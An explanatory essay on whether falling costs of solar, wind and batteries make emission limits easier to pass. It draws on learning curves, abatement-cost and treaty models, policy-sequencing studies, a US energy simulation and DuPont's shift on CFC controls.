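# Cheap clean technology and the political feasibility of emission restrictions

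## The claim and the background it needs

Governments can reduce pollution in two broad ways, restriction and innovation policy. A restriction is any legal limit, ban, phase-out date or price that a government puts on a polluting or risky activity. Innovation policy is public support that makes a cleaner or safer technology better or cheaper, such as research funding or a subsidy for installing solar panels. Many people in climate policy believe that the two help each other. On this view, governments limit pollution once clean technology becomes cheap, so spending on innovation also makes later limits easier to pass.

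In 2021 the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy costs, argued that cheap renewables give countries a compelling reason to phase out coal, as Masterson reported in *Renewables were the world's cheapest source of energy in 2020* (2021). This is the usual form of the claim, and people who make it tend to cite the same three episodes. Many governments set end dates for coal power as gas, wind and solar became able to replace it at an acceptable price. From 2019, many governments also pledged net zero (cutting emissions until removals from the air balance what is left), after the prices of solar panels and batteries had fallen steeply for a decade. In 1987 governments agreed to control CFCs, refrigerant and aerosol chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, after DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support controls and was working on replacements.

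A replacement of that sort is a substitute, meaning a cleaner product or process that does the same job as a polluting one. Two policies are complements if more of one makes the other easier or more valuable, and rivals if more of one reduces support or need for the other. For example, subsidies for electric cars and a future ban on new petrol cars are complements if the subsidies lower prices enough that drivers stop objecting to the ban. They are rivals if the falling prices convince lawmakers that the market will replace petrol cars without a ban. In an intermediate case, the ban passes easily because drivers would have bought electric cars anyway. This non-binding restriction looks like a political success but doesn't reduce emissions.

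### How far costs have fallen

Nobody seriously disputes the fall in costs. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), IRENA's annual survey, uses the levelised cost of electricity, which is the lifetime cost of building, financing and running a plant divided by the electricity it produces. For batteries, the usual reference is a yearly price survey by the research firm BloombergNEF. McKerracher, its head of clean transport, traced the average price of a lithium-ion pack from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2010 to $108 in 2025. The 2026 survey, published on 1 December, puts the average at $117, still 92% below the 2010 price after inflation (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026).

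| Technology | Latest global average | Change since 2010 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power (2025) | $44 per MWh | −89% | Dardour and colleagues |
| Onshore wind (2025) | $33 per MWh | −71% | Dardour and colleagues |
| Offshore wind (2025) | $78 per MWh | −63% | Dardour and colleagues |
| Four-hour grid battery, installed (2025) | $140 per kWh | about −95% | Dardour and colleagues |
| Lithium-ion battery pack (2026) | $117 per kWh | −92% | EconoTimes |

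More than 90% of the large renewable projects that started up in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil plant in the same market. In 2020, the share was 62% by IRENA's count at the time. But a coal phase-out closes existing plants that have already recovered much of their construction cost, so clean power has to be cheaper than the running cost of an old plant, which is harder. Dardour and colleagues note that power from wind farms with batteries is now cheaper than that in several large economies, including China, Germany and the United Kingdom.

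The global averages also depend heavily on China. Excluding China, solar power costs $55 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind $51. Battery prices vary even more by region. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports pack prices of $145 per kWh in North America and $88 in China. BloombergNEF attributes a 16% rise in the North American price to tariffs and the cost of local production. A legislator in Washington therefore faces higher clean technology prices than one in Beijing, partly because of trade policy.

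Costs are also no longer falling at their old pace. Solar power cost the same in 2025 as in 2024 because higher financing costs offset cheaper equipment. Battery prices rose 5% in 2026, only the second increase since the survey began in 2010. Grid storage had the largest increase, with rack prices up 23%. BloombergNEF expects the average battery price to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its battery supply chain research, told Kothari in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that policy swings can move prices in the near term but typically do not change the trajectory over five or ten years.

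Analysts usually describe these declines with a learning curve, in which each doubling of cumulative output (the total quantity ever built) cuts unit cost by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate. If unit cost is C₀ when cumulative output is x₀, then it is C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b) when cumulative output is x, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

Dardour and colleagues estimate a global rate of about 34% for the installed cost of solar and 25% for onshore wind. Five doublings at 34% would cut costs by about 87%, close to the 88% drop in solar installation costs that they record since 2010. However, their regional rates for solar range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. They also attribute the most recent fall in panel prices, of about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories that left producers selling at close to cost. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion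 Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) also cites overcapacity and fierce competition as reasons for that year's drop in battery prices, along with a shift to a cheaper chemistry.

The curve also doesn't show whether building more lowers the cost or a lower cost leads people to build more. In IRENA's own model, both happen. Grubb, Drummond and colleagues (2021), in *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*, reviewed over 200 papers and found that learning-curve studies do not directly test causation, although several other lines of evidence suggest that the effect runs mainly from large-scale deployment to lower cost.

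### Four explanations for the same history

The cost of clean technology fell, and over much of the same period governments adopted emission restrictions. The claim examined here is one explanation of that pattern, and there are at least three others.

The claim is that cheap technology came first and restrictions followed. When a substitute costs less, a limit costs firms and households less, so fewer of them fight it. British climate policy seems to fit. In 2008 the Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, expected offshore wind to cost around £88 per megawatt-hour in 2020, but an auction in 2017 brought it below £65. In 2019 the committee estimated that net zero would cost up to 1–2% of GDP a year, no more than it had once expected an 80% cut to cost. Yet Smeeton's *Decarbonisation is getting cheaper* also reports that the committee credited British support schemes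 for part of the fall in renewable costs. Its chairman, Lord Deben, concluded that "costs fall when there is a concerted effort to act", which nearly reverses the claim by putting action before lower costs.

The reverse of the claim is that restrictions came first and made the technology cheap. The classic example is the American car. President Nixon asked for new clean-air legislation in February 1970, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act that year. New cars had to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 models by the 1976 model year. *Milestones*, a timeline from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists the limits as 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

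Lawmakers knew that no device on sale could deliver those cuts, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from MECA, the trade association of emission-control manufacturers. Senator Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, insisted on cuts faster than existing technology allowed so that companies would have to innovate, National Geographic reports. Tom Cackette, a former California regulator, told Hagerty that power plants could comply with off-the-shelf equipment, but carmakers had to invent the technology they needed. Rules that require such invention are usually called technology-forcing.

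It worked, but late. According to the EPA's chronology, Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit and reset the schedule in 1977, and new cars first met the amended standards in 1981. By then most new cars had a three-way catalytic converter, with an oxygen sensor and an on-board computer to keep it working well.

The EPA says its standards "directly sparked" technologies such as the converter, and elsewhere it lists catalysts among the technologies that were not known in 1970. The second claim is too strong, because the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s, according to Live Science. Carmakers then kept emission-limiting technology off the market for years, in what the government described as a conspiracy, and the matter ended in an antitrust settlement. So the Act forced carmakers to develop and mass-produce something that already existed in crude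 form. The restriction still came before any usable product, but we can't tell from this case what Congress would have done if nobody had built even a crude converter. The case is also better evidence about availability than about price.

Reverse causation is hard to assess for solar and wind because innovation researchers often put restrictions and innovation policy in the same category. They commonly separate "technology-push", such as research grants, from "demand-pull", which is anything that creates a market. Demand-pull includes both carbon prices, which are restrictions, and guaranteed prices for solar power, which are innovation policy. Grubb and colleagues find that every type of demand-pull, including carbon prices, increases patenting in all but a few specific cases, so restrictions do appear to stimulate invention. But the patent studies do not directly connect patents to lower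 costs. The policy credited with making solar cheap was also often a subsidy, which is evidence for public spending on clean technology but only weak evidence that limits on dirty technology brought the price down.

Clean technology and climate policy may also have advanced in alternating small steps, with neither coming first. A modest target or subsidy creates a small market, firms in that market learn to produce more cheaply, and the next government can afford a larger step. Jessika Trancik of MIT and her colleagues made this case before the 2015 Paris climate talks, and Stauffer (2016) describes their findings in *Study addresses the connection between technology development and emissions-reduction policies*. Between 2000 and 2014, the world's solar capacity grew 126-fold while the price of a panel fell 86%, and wind capacity grew 23-fold while the cost of wind power fell 35%. Public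 research money helped, but Trancik's group gave much of the credit to policies that enlarged the market by rewarding the use of clean technology. Trancik compared these uncoordinated national efforts to a relay race, with Japan and then Germany leading on solar, and the United States, Germany and finally China leading on wind.

The group also estimated that the pledges countries brought to Paris implied about 860 gigawatts of solar by 2030, and that building that much would roughly halve the cost of solar power. Countries could then install 40% more for the same money. American negotiators used the analysis to argue that countries should revisit their pledges every five years.

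By the end of 2025 the world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar, according to Dardour and colleagues, almost three times what the Paris pledges implied for 2030. Deployment and falling costs evidently did reinforce each other. But since the market passed the target by so much, five years early, the target was probably not what held emissions down. The first step of the alternating story, that deployment lowers costs, is well supported. There is less evidence for the second, that governments respond to lower costs by tightening their limits. Trancik described this response as something countries could choose to do, so the claim depends on whether they did.

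Finally, something else, most obviously public alarm, may have driven both cheap technology and strict rules. A frightened public can demand limits and also pay for research, in which case the two will appear together even if neither affects the other. The car story offers slight evidence of this, since Los Angeles smog prompted Houdry to work on his converter years before Congress acted on car exhaust.

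Fear about fuel supplies can play the same role. After the war on Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the International Energy Agency found that renewable energy had risen to the top of the policy agenda in many countries (Beer, 2026, *IEA Sees Renewables Surging World-Wide as Countries Seek Energy Security, Lower Costs*). A researcher who looked only at costs and policies in 2026 could easily attribute decisions to the price of solar panels when the price of gas had more influence. But governments responded to the shock in different ways. The Philippines sped up grid connections for 1,471 megawatts of renewable projects, while Thailand restarted coal capacity as it explored more hydropower.

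No single kind of evidence can tell these explanations apart. Theory and simulation can show that cheap technology could weaken resistance to a limit, and on what assumptions it would strengthen it, but not what happened. Case histories are the best check on whether the limit or the cheap substitute came first, and they preserve the reasons people gave at the time. However, there are few of them, writers favour the successes, and a politician's stated reason may only be the one that sounded best. Records of pledges cover most of the world and carry exact dates, but a pledge is easy to make and so a poor guide to what a government will impose. Statistical studies can compare many countries and allow for a shared cause if somebody has measured it, but panels and batteries trade on world markets, which leaves less variation between countries. Grubb and colleagues add that econometric work can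 show that two things are connected but is less suited to showing why, while the reverse is generally true of qualitative work. Survey experiments can vary the stated cost of a policy and hold everything else fixed, which deals with reverse causation, but the respondents are voters, not ministers. Sectors without cheap substitutes provide a comparison, because if governments restricted steel or aviation as firmly as coal power, cheapness could hardly be the deciding factor. Where governments repeal limits while the technology stays cheap, low cost was not enough to keep those limits in place, though it may still have helped to get them adopted.

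## What theory and simulations predict

Economists usually analyse this question using the marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions. It rises as the cut gets deeper, because firms make the cheapest cuts first. Suppose it is 2q dollars per tonne once a country's emissions are q% below their starting level, and that each tonne avoided prevents $60 of damage. At a 10% cut the next tonne costs $20, and at 30% it costs $60. Further cuts would cost more than the damage they prevent, so the best cut is 30%. The government can cap emissions at that level, or it can set a carbon price (a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide) of $60, and firms will make every cut that costs less than the charge.

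Now suppose innovation halves the marginal cost, to q dollars. The best cut doubles to 60%, and the carbon price needed for the old 30% cut falls from $60 to $30. If the country started with 100 tonnes of emissions, each per cent is one tonne, and the totals are as follows.

| Case | Cut | Carbon price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology, best cut | 30% | $60 | $900 |
| Cheaper technology, same cut | 30% | $30 | $450 |
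| Cheaper technology, same total cost | 42% | $42 | $900 |
| Cheaper technology, best cut | 60% | $60 | $1,800 |

If the government keeps its old target, the country saves $450 and emissions stay the same. If voters will accept the old total cost but no more, the government can raise the cut to 42%. The best cut costs $1,800, twice what the country paid before the technology got cheaper. This deeper cut is worth the money, but persuading voters to accept it may not be any easier.

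It is also hard to say which of these policies is the strictest, because stringency can mean either the cut a restriction requires or the price it puts on emissions. When the country moves from a 30% cut at $60 to a 42% cut at $42, a researcher who compares targets would record a stricter policy, while one who compares carbon prices would record a weaker one.

The example also assumes that innovation makes every cut cheaper, which real innovation rarely does. Suppose cheap solar power halves the cost of cutting the first 30% of emissions but leaves deeper cuts, in steel or aviation, as expensive as before. The best cut then stays at 30%, so the country saves money but has no new economic reason to adopt a stricter limit.

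The result changes again if the clean option becomes cheaper than the dirty one for the first 40% of emissions, so that the marginal cost of cuts is q − 40 dollars. Firms will make those cuts without any law. A cap requiring a 30% cut would therefore be non-binding, and it would pass easily because nobody would lose by it. At most, it would insure against clean equipment later becoming more expensive or fossil fuel becoming cheaper. A cap requiring a 60% cut would still bind and would still have opponents.

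### How lower costs could change the politics

The example has one decision-maker who weighs total costs against total benefits. In a real legislature, the people who pay for a limit are often not the people who gain from it, and cheaper technology can change what each group wants.

In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to put a price on carbon, but it died in the Senate. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, attributes this to senators of both parties who worried about their constituents' energy bills. Americans drive about twice as far as people in 19 other wealthy democracies and pay about half as much for petrol, so a carbon price would affect a large part of their spending. It costs a household most when it has no affordable alternative to its petrol car. Once an electric car costs about the same, the household can avoid the charge by switching, and the carbon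 price can cost it little more than the difference in price between the two cars.

Tastes may shift as well. In the model in *Green Transition with Dynamic Social Preferences* (2025), people want green goods more when they see others buying them. A moderate tax can then complete the shift to green goods, and the government may be able to remove the tax afterwards. A government that ignored the change in tastes would set a higher tax than it needed and cause a larger shock to consumption.

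Companies often matter more than voters in climate politics. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) starts from the standard political-economy argument that opponents of a climate policy can organise much more easily than supporters, because its costs fall on a few well-organised industries while its benefits are spread across the world and across generations. A clean-technology industry gives the policy some organised supporters, since a company that installs solar panels, for example, gains customers when coal power gets more expensive. In 2010, renewable energy companies and electric utilities helped defend California's greenhouse gas rules against a ballot initiative that sought in effect to repeal them.

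The utilities are an example of old firms that switch sides. California's had come to own wind and solar plants or to buy from them on long contracts, so stricter rules threatened less of their business and favoured some of it. A manufacturer can even welcome a ban on its own product, if it has a replacement ready and its competitors do not. The replacement doesn't have to be cheap. A firm with an expensive one may want the ban more, because without a ban nobody would buy it. DuPont, for example, supported controls on CFCs when the replacements were still expected to cost several times as much.

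A clean-technology lobby can grow while the technology is still expensive. Germany began to build up a renewable industry with guaranteed prices in 2000, when solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Innovation policy can therefore change the politics of emission limits before it lowers costs much, an effect that a study of prices alone would miss.

Governments also fear that foreign competitors will undercut their industries. If one country makes its steelmakers use a costly clean process, production and its emissions may move to countries without that rule, which economists call leakage. Governments worry less about this as the cost of the clean process approaches that of the dirty one. Until then, they tend to make concessions to the industries that complain. By 2016, Germany had exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity,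 from some or all of the surcharge that paid for renewables. Pahle and colleagues also describe a "reverse leakage", in which one country's spending makes clean technology cheaper everywhere and so changes its neighbours' politics.

Firms may not switch to clean technology even when it is cheap and switching would be profitable. In *The green transition of firms* (2024), which models companies competing with either green or brown technology, adjustment costs can hold back the switch. The threat of a future green tax prompts firms to switch, and technical progress makes the threat more effective by raising the return to switching, so innovation and restriction are complements. But the model also implies that the government should keep the threat high no matter how green the industry has become.

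### Why countries join treaties

Pollution that crosses borders adds a further problem, because no court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) uses two models to show that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. The common summary of the theory, that treaties form when cooperation is cheap, is roughly right for one of the models but leaves out the most important part.

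Barrett works through the simpler model in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Each of N identical countries receives wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total cut in pollution across all countries, q is the country's own cut, w is the benefit to each country of one more unit cut, and c sets how steeply costs rise. A country that acts alone cuts until its marginal cost, cq, equals its own benefit, w, so it chooses q = w/c. If all countries acted together, each would also count the benefit to the other N − 1 and would choose Nw/c.

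The FAO report gives an example with ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25. Without a treaty, each country cuts 40 units and gains 3,800. If all ten cooperated, each would cut 400 and gain 20,000. If only three countries have a treaty, each member cuts 120 units and gains 4,600, while each outsider still cuts 40 and gains 6,200 because it benefits from the members' cuts. A fourth country would gain only 5,600 by joining, so the treaty stays at three members. The ten countries together then gain 57,200 out of a possible 200,000.

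Cheaper technology doesn't bring more countries into this treaty. If c halves, every country cuts twice as much, inside the treaty or out, and every payoff doubles. The fourth country still stays out, because it would get 11,200 by joining and 12,400 by not joining. The gap between the world's total payoff without a treaty and with full cooperation also doubles, from 162,000 to 324,000.

In Barrett's other model, low costs do go with large treaties. Countries deal with one another repeatedly, so members can punish a country that defects, but the punishment can be only as severe as they would be willing to carry out instead of renegotiating. In the FAO report's version, each unit of abatement costs a fixed amount d and brings a smaller benefit than the one before. With the report's benefit figures, lowering d from 0.99 to 0.65 raises the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation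 from 67 to 102. But for any given number of countries, it also shrinks the gain from cooperating by more than half. If there are 100 countries, those acting alone achieve about 1% of the full-cooperation emission cut when d is 0.99 and about a third of it when d is 0.65.

A variant of the model, in which rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve species, shows the same pattern in an extreme form. As the cost parameter falls from 10 to 0.01, the number of countries that can cooperate fully rises from 3 to 71, while the total gain from cooperation, calculated for 20 countries, drops from 1,823 to 0.02.

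Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, concluded that all countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed". Such an agreement is a larger-scale version of the non-binding restriction. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) reaches a similar result with more general assumptions. Large coalitions become stable only when abatement costs fall substantially, and then countries could get the same benefits by acting independently.

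Barrett thought that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, might be such a case. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, his closing chapter of the FAO report, cites a 1988 EPA estimate that the treaty's controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country joined. He inferred that the treaty may not have achieved much more than countries would have done anyway. That is persuasive for the United States but much less so for countries with less to gain or less money. The treaty's ban on trade in CFCs with non-members gave those countries a separate reason to join. The simplest models leave out trade sanctions, so they probably understate what a well-designed treaty can do.

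Cleaner technology can even break up a treaty. In *Cleaner Technologies and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Benchekroun and Ray Chaudhuri (2015) model countries that think several moves ahead before they defect. They find that lower emissions per unit of output may improve or damage the chances of an agreement, and that a small change in technology can make the stable number of members jump. In an earlier version, they showed that cleaner technology could cause an agreement among all countries to collapse, leaving global emissions higher than before. This was more likely if much pollution had already built up when the technology arrived. Technology that makes production cleaner is not quite the same as technology that makes emission cuts cheaper, because lower emissions per unit also give a country some reason to produce more.

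### When cheap technology works against limits

Cheap technology also lets governments argue that limits are unnecessary because the market will reduce emissions anyway. In the example where the substitute is cheaper for the first 40% of emissions, this argument is correct for a limit that requires a 30% cut but wrong for one that requires a 60% cut. Voters may find it hard to tell the two cases apart, and a minister can cite cheap solar panels as evidence in both.

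Whether innovation and restriction help or undermine each other depends partly on how much of the problem the cheap substitute covers. If clean options have become cheaper but still cost more than dirty ones across most of the economy, the market won't deliver the needed cut on its own and a limit has become less painful, so the two should help each other. If the substitute is already cheaper for nearly all the emissions that voters have in mind, a limit looks redundant. The need for a limit also depends on how fast emissions have to fall. Without one, companies replace equipment roughly as it wears out, and a coal plant can run for decades. A government that wants the plant closed in ten years still needs a rule, however cheap new solar power is.

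The effect of cheaper technology also depends on the government's goal. A government that weighs the cost of cutting each tonne of emissions against the damage that tonne would cause will tighten its limit as costs fall. One that only wants to meet an announced target will treat the savings as a reason to ease its policy, and in the worked example it would let the carbon price drop from $60 to $30.

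The design of the restriction can determine whether cheaper technology leads to deeper cuts without a new political decision. If the law sets a fixed carbon price of $60, cheaper technology doubles the cut to 60%. If the law sets a cap that requires a 30% cut, cheaper technology only lowers the permit price, and deeper cuts require new legislation. Pahle and colleagues observed the second outcome in California and Germany, where subsidies for renewables pushed down the permit price under an emissions cap. They noted that permit prices around the world have tended to stay low or fall, whereas economists' models of ambitious climate policy have them rising. They favour a minimum price, which California already has, because it makes firms keep cutting emissions after the technology gets cheaper.

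Finally, the new companies have to want the emission limit. A solar developer that competes with coal gains from a carbon price, but one that depends on a guaranteed tariff may care far more about the tariff. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the German renewable industry became a significant opponent of stricter carbon pricing because the stricter price was meant to replace the support it depended on. If that is typical, innovation policy creates a lobby for more innovation policy rather than for emission restrictions.

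### Policy sequencing

The most developed version of the optimistic prediction is policy sequencing, which means adopting policies in an order chosen so that earlier ones weaken the obstacles to later, stricter ones. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argued in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* that California and the European Union had followed such an order by supporting clean technology first. In their account, this support built up economic interest groups in favour of further emission cuts and made those cuts cheaper, and most of it came before any direct price on carbon.

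Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, turned the idea into a general framework, which their 2017 working paper sets out at length. They name four obstacles and suggest early policies that might remove each one.

Cost is the most familiar obstacle. A government can subsidise an expensive technology until it matures, then phase out the subsidy, for example through an expiry date in the law, and phase in an economy-wide carbon price. The second obstacle is that the losers are organised and the winners are not. Early policy can create winners, as German law did by directing support to new manufacturers and investors instead of the big utilities. It can also reduce the losers' opposition with exemptions or free permits. These concessions can be temporary. The EU's carbon market, for example, first gave power companies free permits and later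 made them bid at auction.

Weak institutions are a third obstacle. An agency that spends years on easier rules gains staff, data and some trust, as California's Air Resources Board did through decades of work on smog before it took on greenhouse gases. Governments can also choose an early policy that fewer people have the power to block. An EU-wide carbon tax would have required the consent of every member state, which was a decisive reason the EU set up a carbon market instead. In Germany, the economics ministry obstructed renewables, so the environment minister got responsibility for them moved to his own ministry in 2002.

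The last obstacle is the free riding that Barrett analysed. Pahle and colleagues suggest linking carbon markets, paying reluctant countries to join, and spreading cheap technology abroad. In Barrett's models, however, cheap technology may lead countries to cut more on their own without making them readier to accept a binding limit.

Pahle and colleagues' clearest example of what the sequences achieved is the share of renewables in electricity. Germany and California both began the 2000s with a target of 20% by 2020. They later raised it to 30% and 33%, and then set longer-term targets of at least 80% by 2050 in Germany and 50% by 2030 in California. Pahle and colleagues think falling costs were very likely essential to Germany's later targets. But a renewables target requires more clean power and doesn't by itself close a coal plant. The EU's emissions cap is a better example of a tightening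 restriction. At the time of the paper, negotiators were discussing whether to lower the cap by 2.2% a year instead of 1.74%. Pahle and colleagues suggest that free permits for heavy industry may have been essential to getting that far, which would be a success for compensation more than for cheap technology.

They acknowledge that the theory is hard to prove. Showing that a sequence worked requires evidence that an obstacle existed, that an earlier policy helped remove it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. Two places already regarded as leaders can't settle this. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) later looked for the pattern across the G20 economies.

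Meckling and colleagues, who favour sequencing, also warn of "excess rent capture and lock-in". Rent capture means that companies receive more subsidy than they needed to build a project and keep the excess as profit. Lock-in means that an early policy creates interests or equipment that make the next step harder. The gas plants that replaced coal in North America cut emissions, but their owners may become a new bloc against deeper cuts. Rules that apply only to new factories have a similar problem, because the exemption for old ones is very hard to remove.

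Subsidies can also become too expensive before they make emission restrictions politically feasible. The surcharge on German electricity bills rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, after a rush to build solar plants that were still costly. Public criticism then pushed the government to reform the subsidies and later to set them by auction. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues more generally that the bill grows as deployment and interest groups grow, and that its burden may fall unfairly. The policy can therefore become more expensive and less popular even as the technology gets cheaper per unit.

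The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy on a large scale. Driscoll considers it the right first step for the United States because it would have given households cheap alternatives before any carbon price was introduced. Congress cut back many of those subsidies in 2025, when no carbon price was yet in prospect.

### A simulation of the United States

*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of putting subsidies first in the United States. The study, published online in *Nature Climate Change* in December 2025, uses GCAM-USA, a computer model of energy supply and demand in all 50 states. The model moves forward in five-year steps and finds the prices that balance each market. The researchers ran it with subsidies for clean technology, with an economy-wide carbon price, and with subsidies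 followed by a carbon price.

*Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (Peng 2026) gives the dates for each pathway. The last column of the table, from Peng's essay *What About Emissions?*, compares the carbon price each pathway needs in 2050 with the price needed with no subsidies and a carbon price starting in 2025. That comparison case cuts emissions by 80% by 2050, and the pathways with a later carbon price must keep to the same total emissions over the whole period.

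| Pathway | Subsidies | Carbon price | Price needed in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price only | None | 2025–2050 | Baseline |
| Subsidies only | 2020–2050 | None | None |
| Ten-year delay | 2020–2030 | 2035–2050 | 11% higher |
| Twenty-year delay | 2020–2040 | 2045–2050 | Up to 40% higher |
| Stop-start subsidies, twenty-year delay | 2020 and 2030–2040 | 2045–2050 | 67% higher |

Subsidies alone cut carbon dioxide from the energy system by 32% between 2015 and 2030. After that they achieve less and less, because each extra dollar goes to technology that is already competitive and clean energy subsidies don't make fossil fuels more expensive. Oil and gas use stays high in many parts of the economy. In the university news release *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*, Clark links consistent incentives to an 80% reduction by mid-century.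 According to Peng, however, subsidies alone don't achieve deep decarbonisation by then in the main scenarios.

In the simulation, the country that subsidised clean technology first needs a slightly higher carbon price in 2050, so cheaper technology does not make later limits milder. The subsidies lower costs, but the country emits more while it delays restrictions and must make deeper cuts later. In the earlier example, if learning lowers the marginal cost from 2q to 1.5q while the delay raises the necessary cut from 30% to 45%, the carbon price rises from $60 to $67.50. Faster innovation counteracts this effect, and the price needed in 2050 fell when the simulation included it.

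A twenty-year delay also makes the country rely much more on machines and plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which nobody has yet built at close to that scale.

The 67% figure combines the effects of interrupted subsidies and a late carbon price. With the same late price but steady subsidies, the figure is up to 40%. With a gap in subsidies in 2025, emissions fall 24% by 2030 instead of 32%. David Victor, who co-wrote the study, told Clark that companies delay investment when policy is unpredictable. Models that solve one period at a time usually assume that companies don't look ahead, so the simulation probably captures the effect of the lost subsidies better than the effect of companies fearing further losses. Stop-start policy could therefore cost more than the simulation estimates. Peng doubts that a government would impose such a steep carbon price so late, and expects it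 to settle for a weaker target.

In the simulation, ten years of political preparation raise the carbon price by 11%, which seems modest, but the simulation can't show that the preparation works. Each scenario switches from subsidies to a carbon price on a fixed date, and the model calculates what follows. It doesn't include policy decisions by voters, companies or legislatures, so a country would adopt the carbon price on schedule whether it had built a strong clean industry or a lobby for permanent subsidies. Peng says modellers should next simulate how early subsidies change costs and coalitions, and how those changes affect whether a carbon price is ever adopted.

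## How the chemical industry came to support ozone controls

The Montreal Protocol is a good test of whether a cheap substitute has to come before an emission limit, because company and government records show which chemicals they had, which controls they would accept, and when. In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) reconstructed DuPont's decisions with help from company officials, though they do not fully accept the company's account of its motives.

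### Aerosols first, 1974 to 1981

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and a thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. DuPont helped pay for an industry research programme and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

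Aerosol sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, since pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job without them. Johnson Wax, a large household products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed before any national law required it. Congress passed a ban on CFC aerosols in August 1977, to take effect by 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries acted at about the same time. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) calls these "zero-cost unilateral moves" that took little research.

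Aerosols fit the usual claim about cheap technology. A good substitute existed, companies were already moving to it, and DuPont lost its campaign to defend the old product. But success with aerosols didn't lead to limits on refrigeration or foam, where substitutes were worse. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to regulate those uses too, DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16% to 2–4%, the Reagan administration had no enthusiasm for new regulation, and the proposal stalled.

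The aerosol ban also left American producers with idle capacity. CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. American firms lost an estimated 20% of the world market while European producers such as ICI kept selling CFCs for sprays. DuPont had learned that if limits were coming, it was better off with ones that also applied to its foreign competitors.

Meanwhile, DuPont's scientists had been looking for chemicals to replace CFCs in other uses. By the late 1970s they had identified several, but all were too toxic or too costly. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. According to Dugoua, manufacturers at the time estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they saw little sign of regulation that would make customers pay the higher price. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope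 to compete because they were more expensive".

### DuPont changes sides, 1985 to 1988

In the spring of 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Models had not predicted it, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were responsible, but the discovery revived the political issue. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and EPA officials said publicly that only an 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

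In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to review the evidence in light of CFC production, which was growing again by several per cent a year. Almost every scenario they tested showed significant ozone loss. The company's internal assessment recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed also thought that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed international limits, and DuPont then announced its own change of policy.

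Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the decision also made commercial sense. CFCs had become a bulk commodity with low profits, and DuPont had to give large customers big discounts. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. The replacements were difficult to make and required investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer companies would compete to sell them. But DuPont needed governments to create a market for them.

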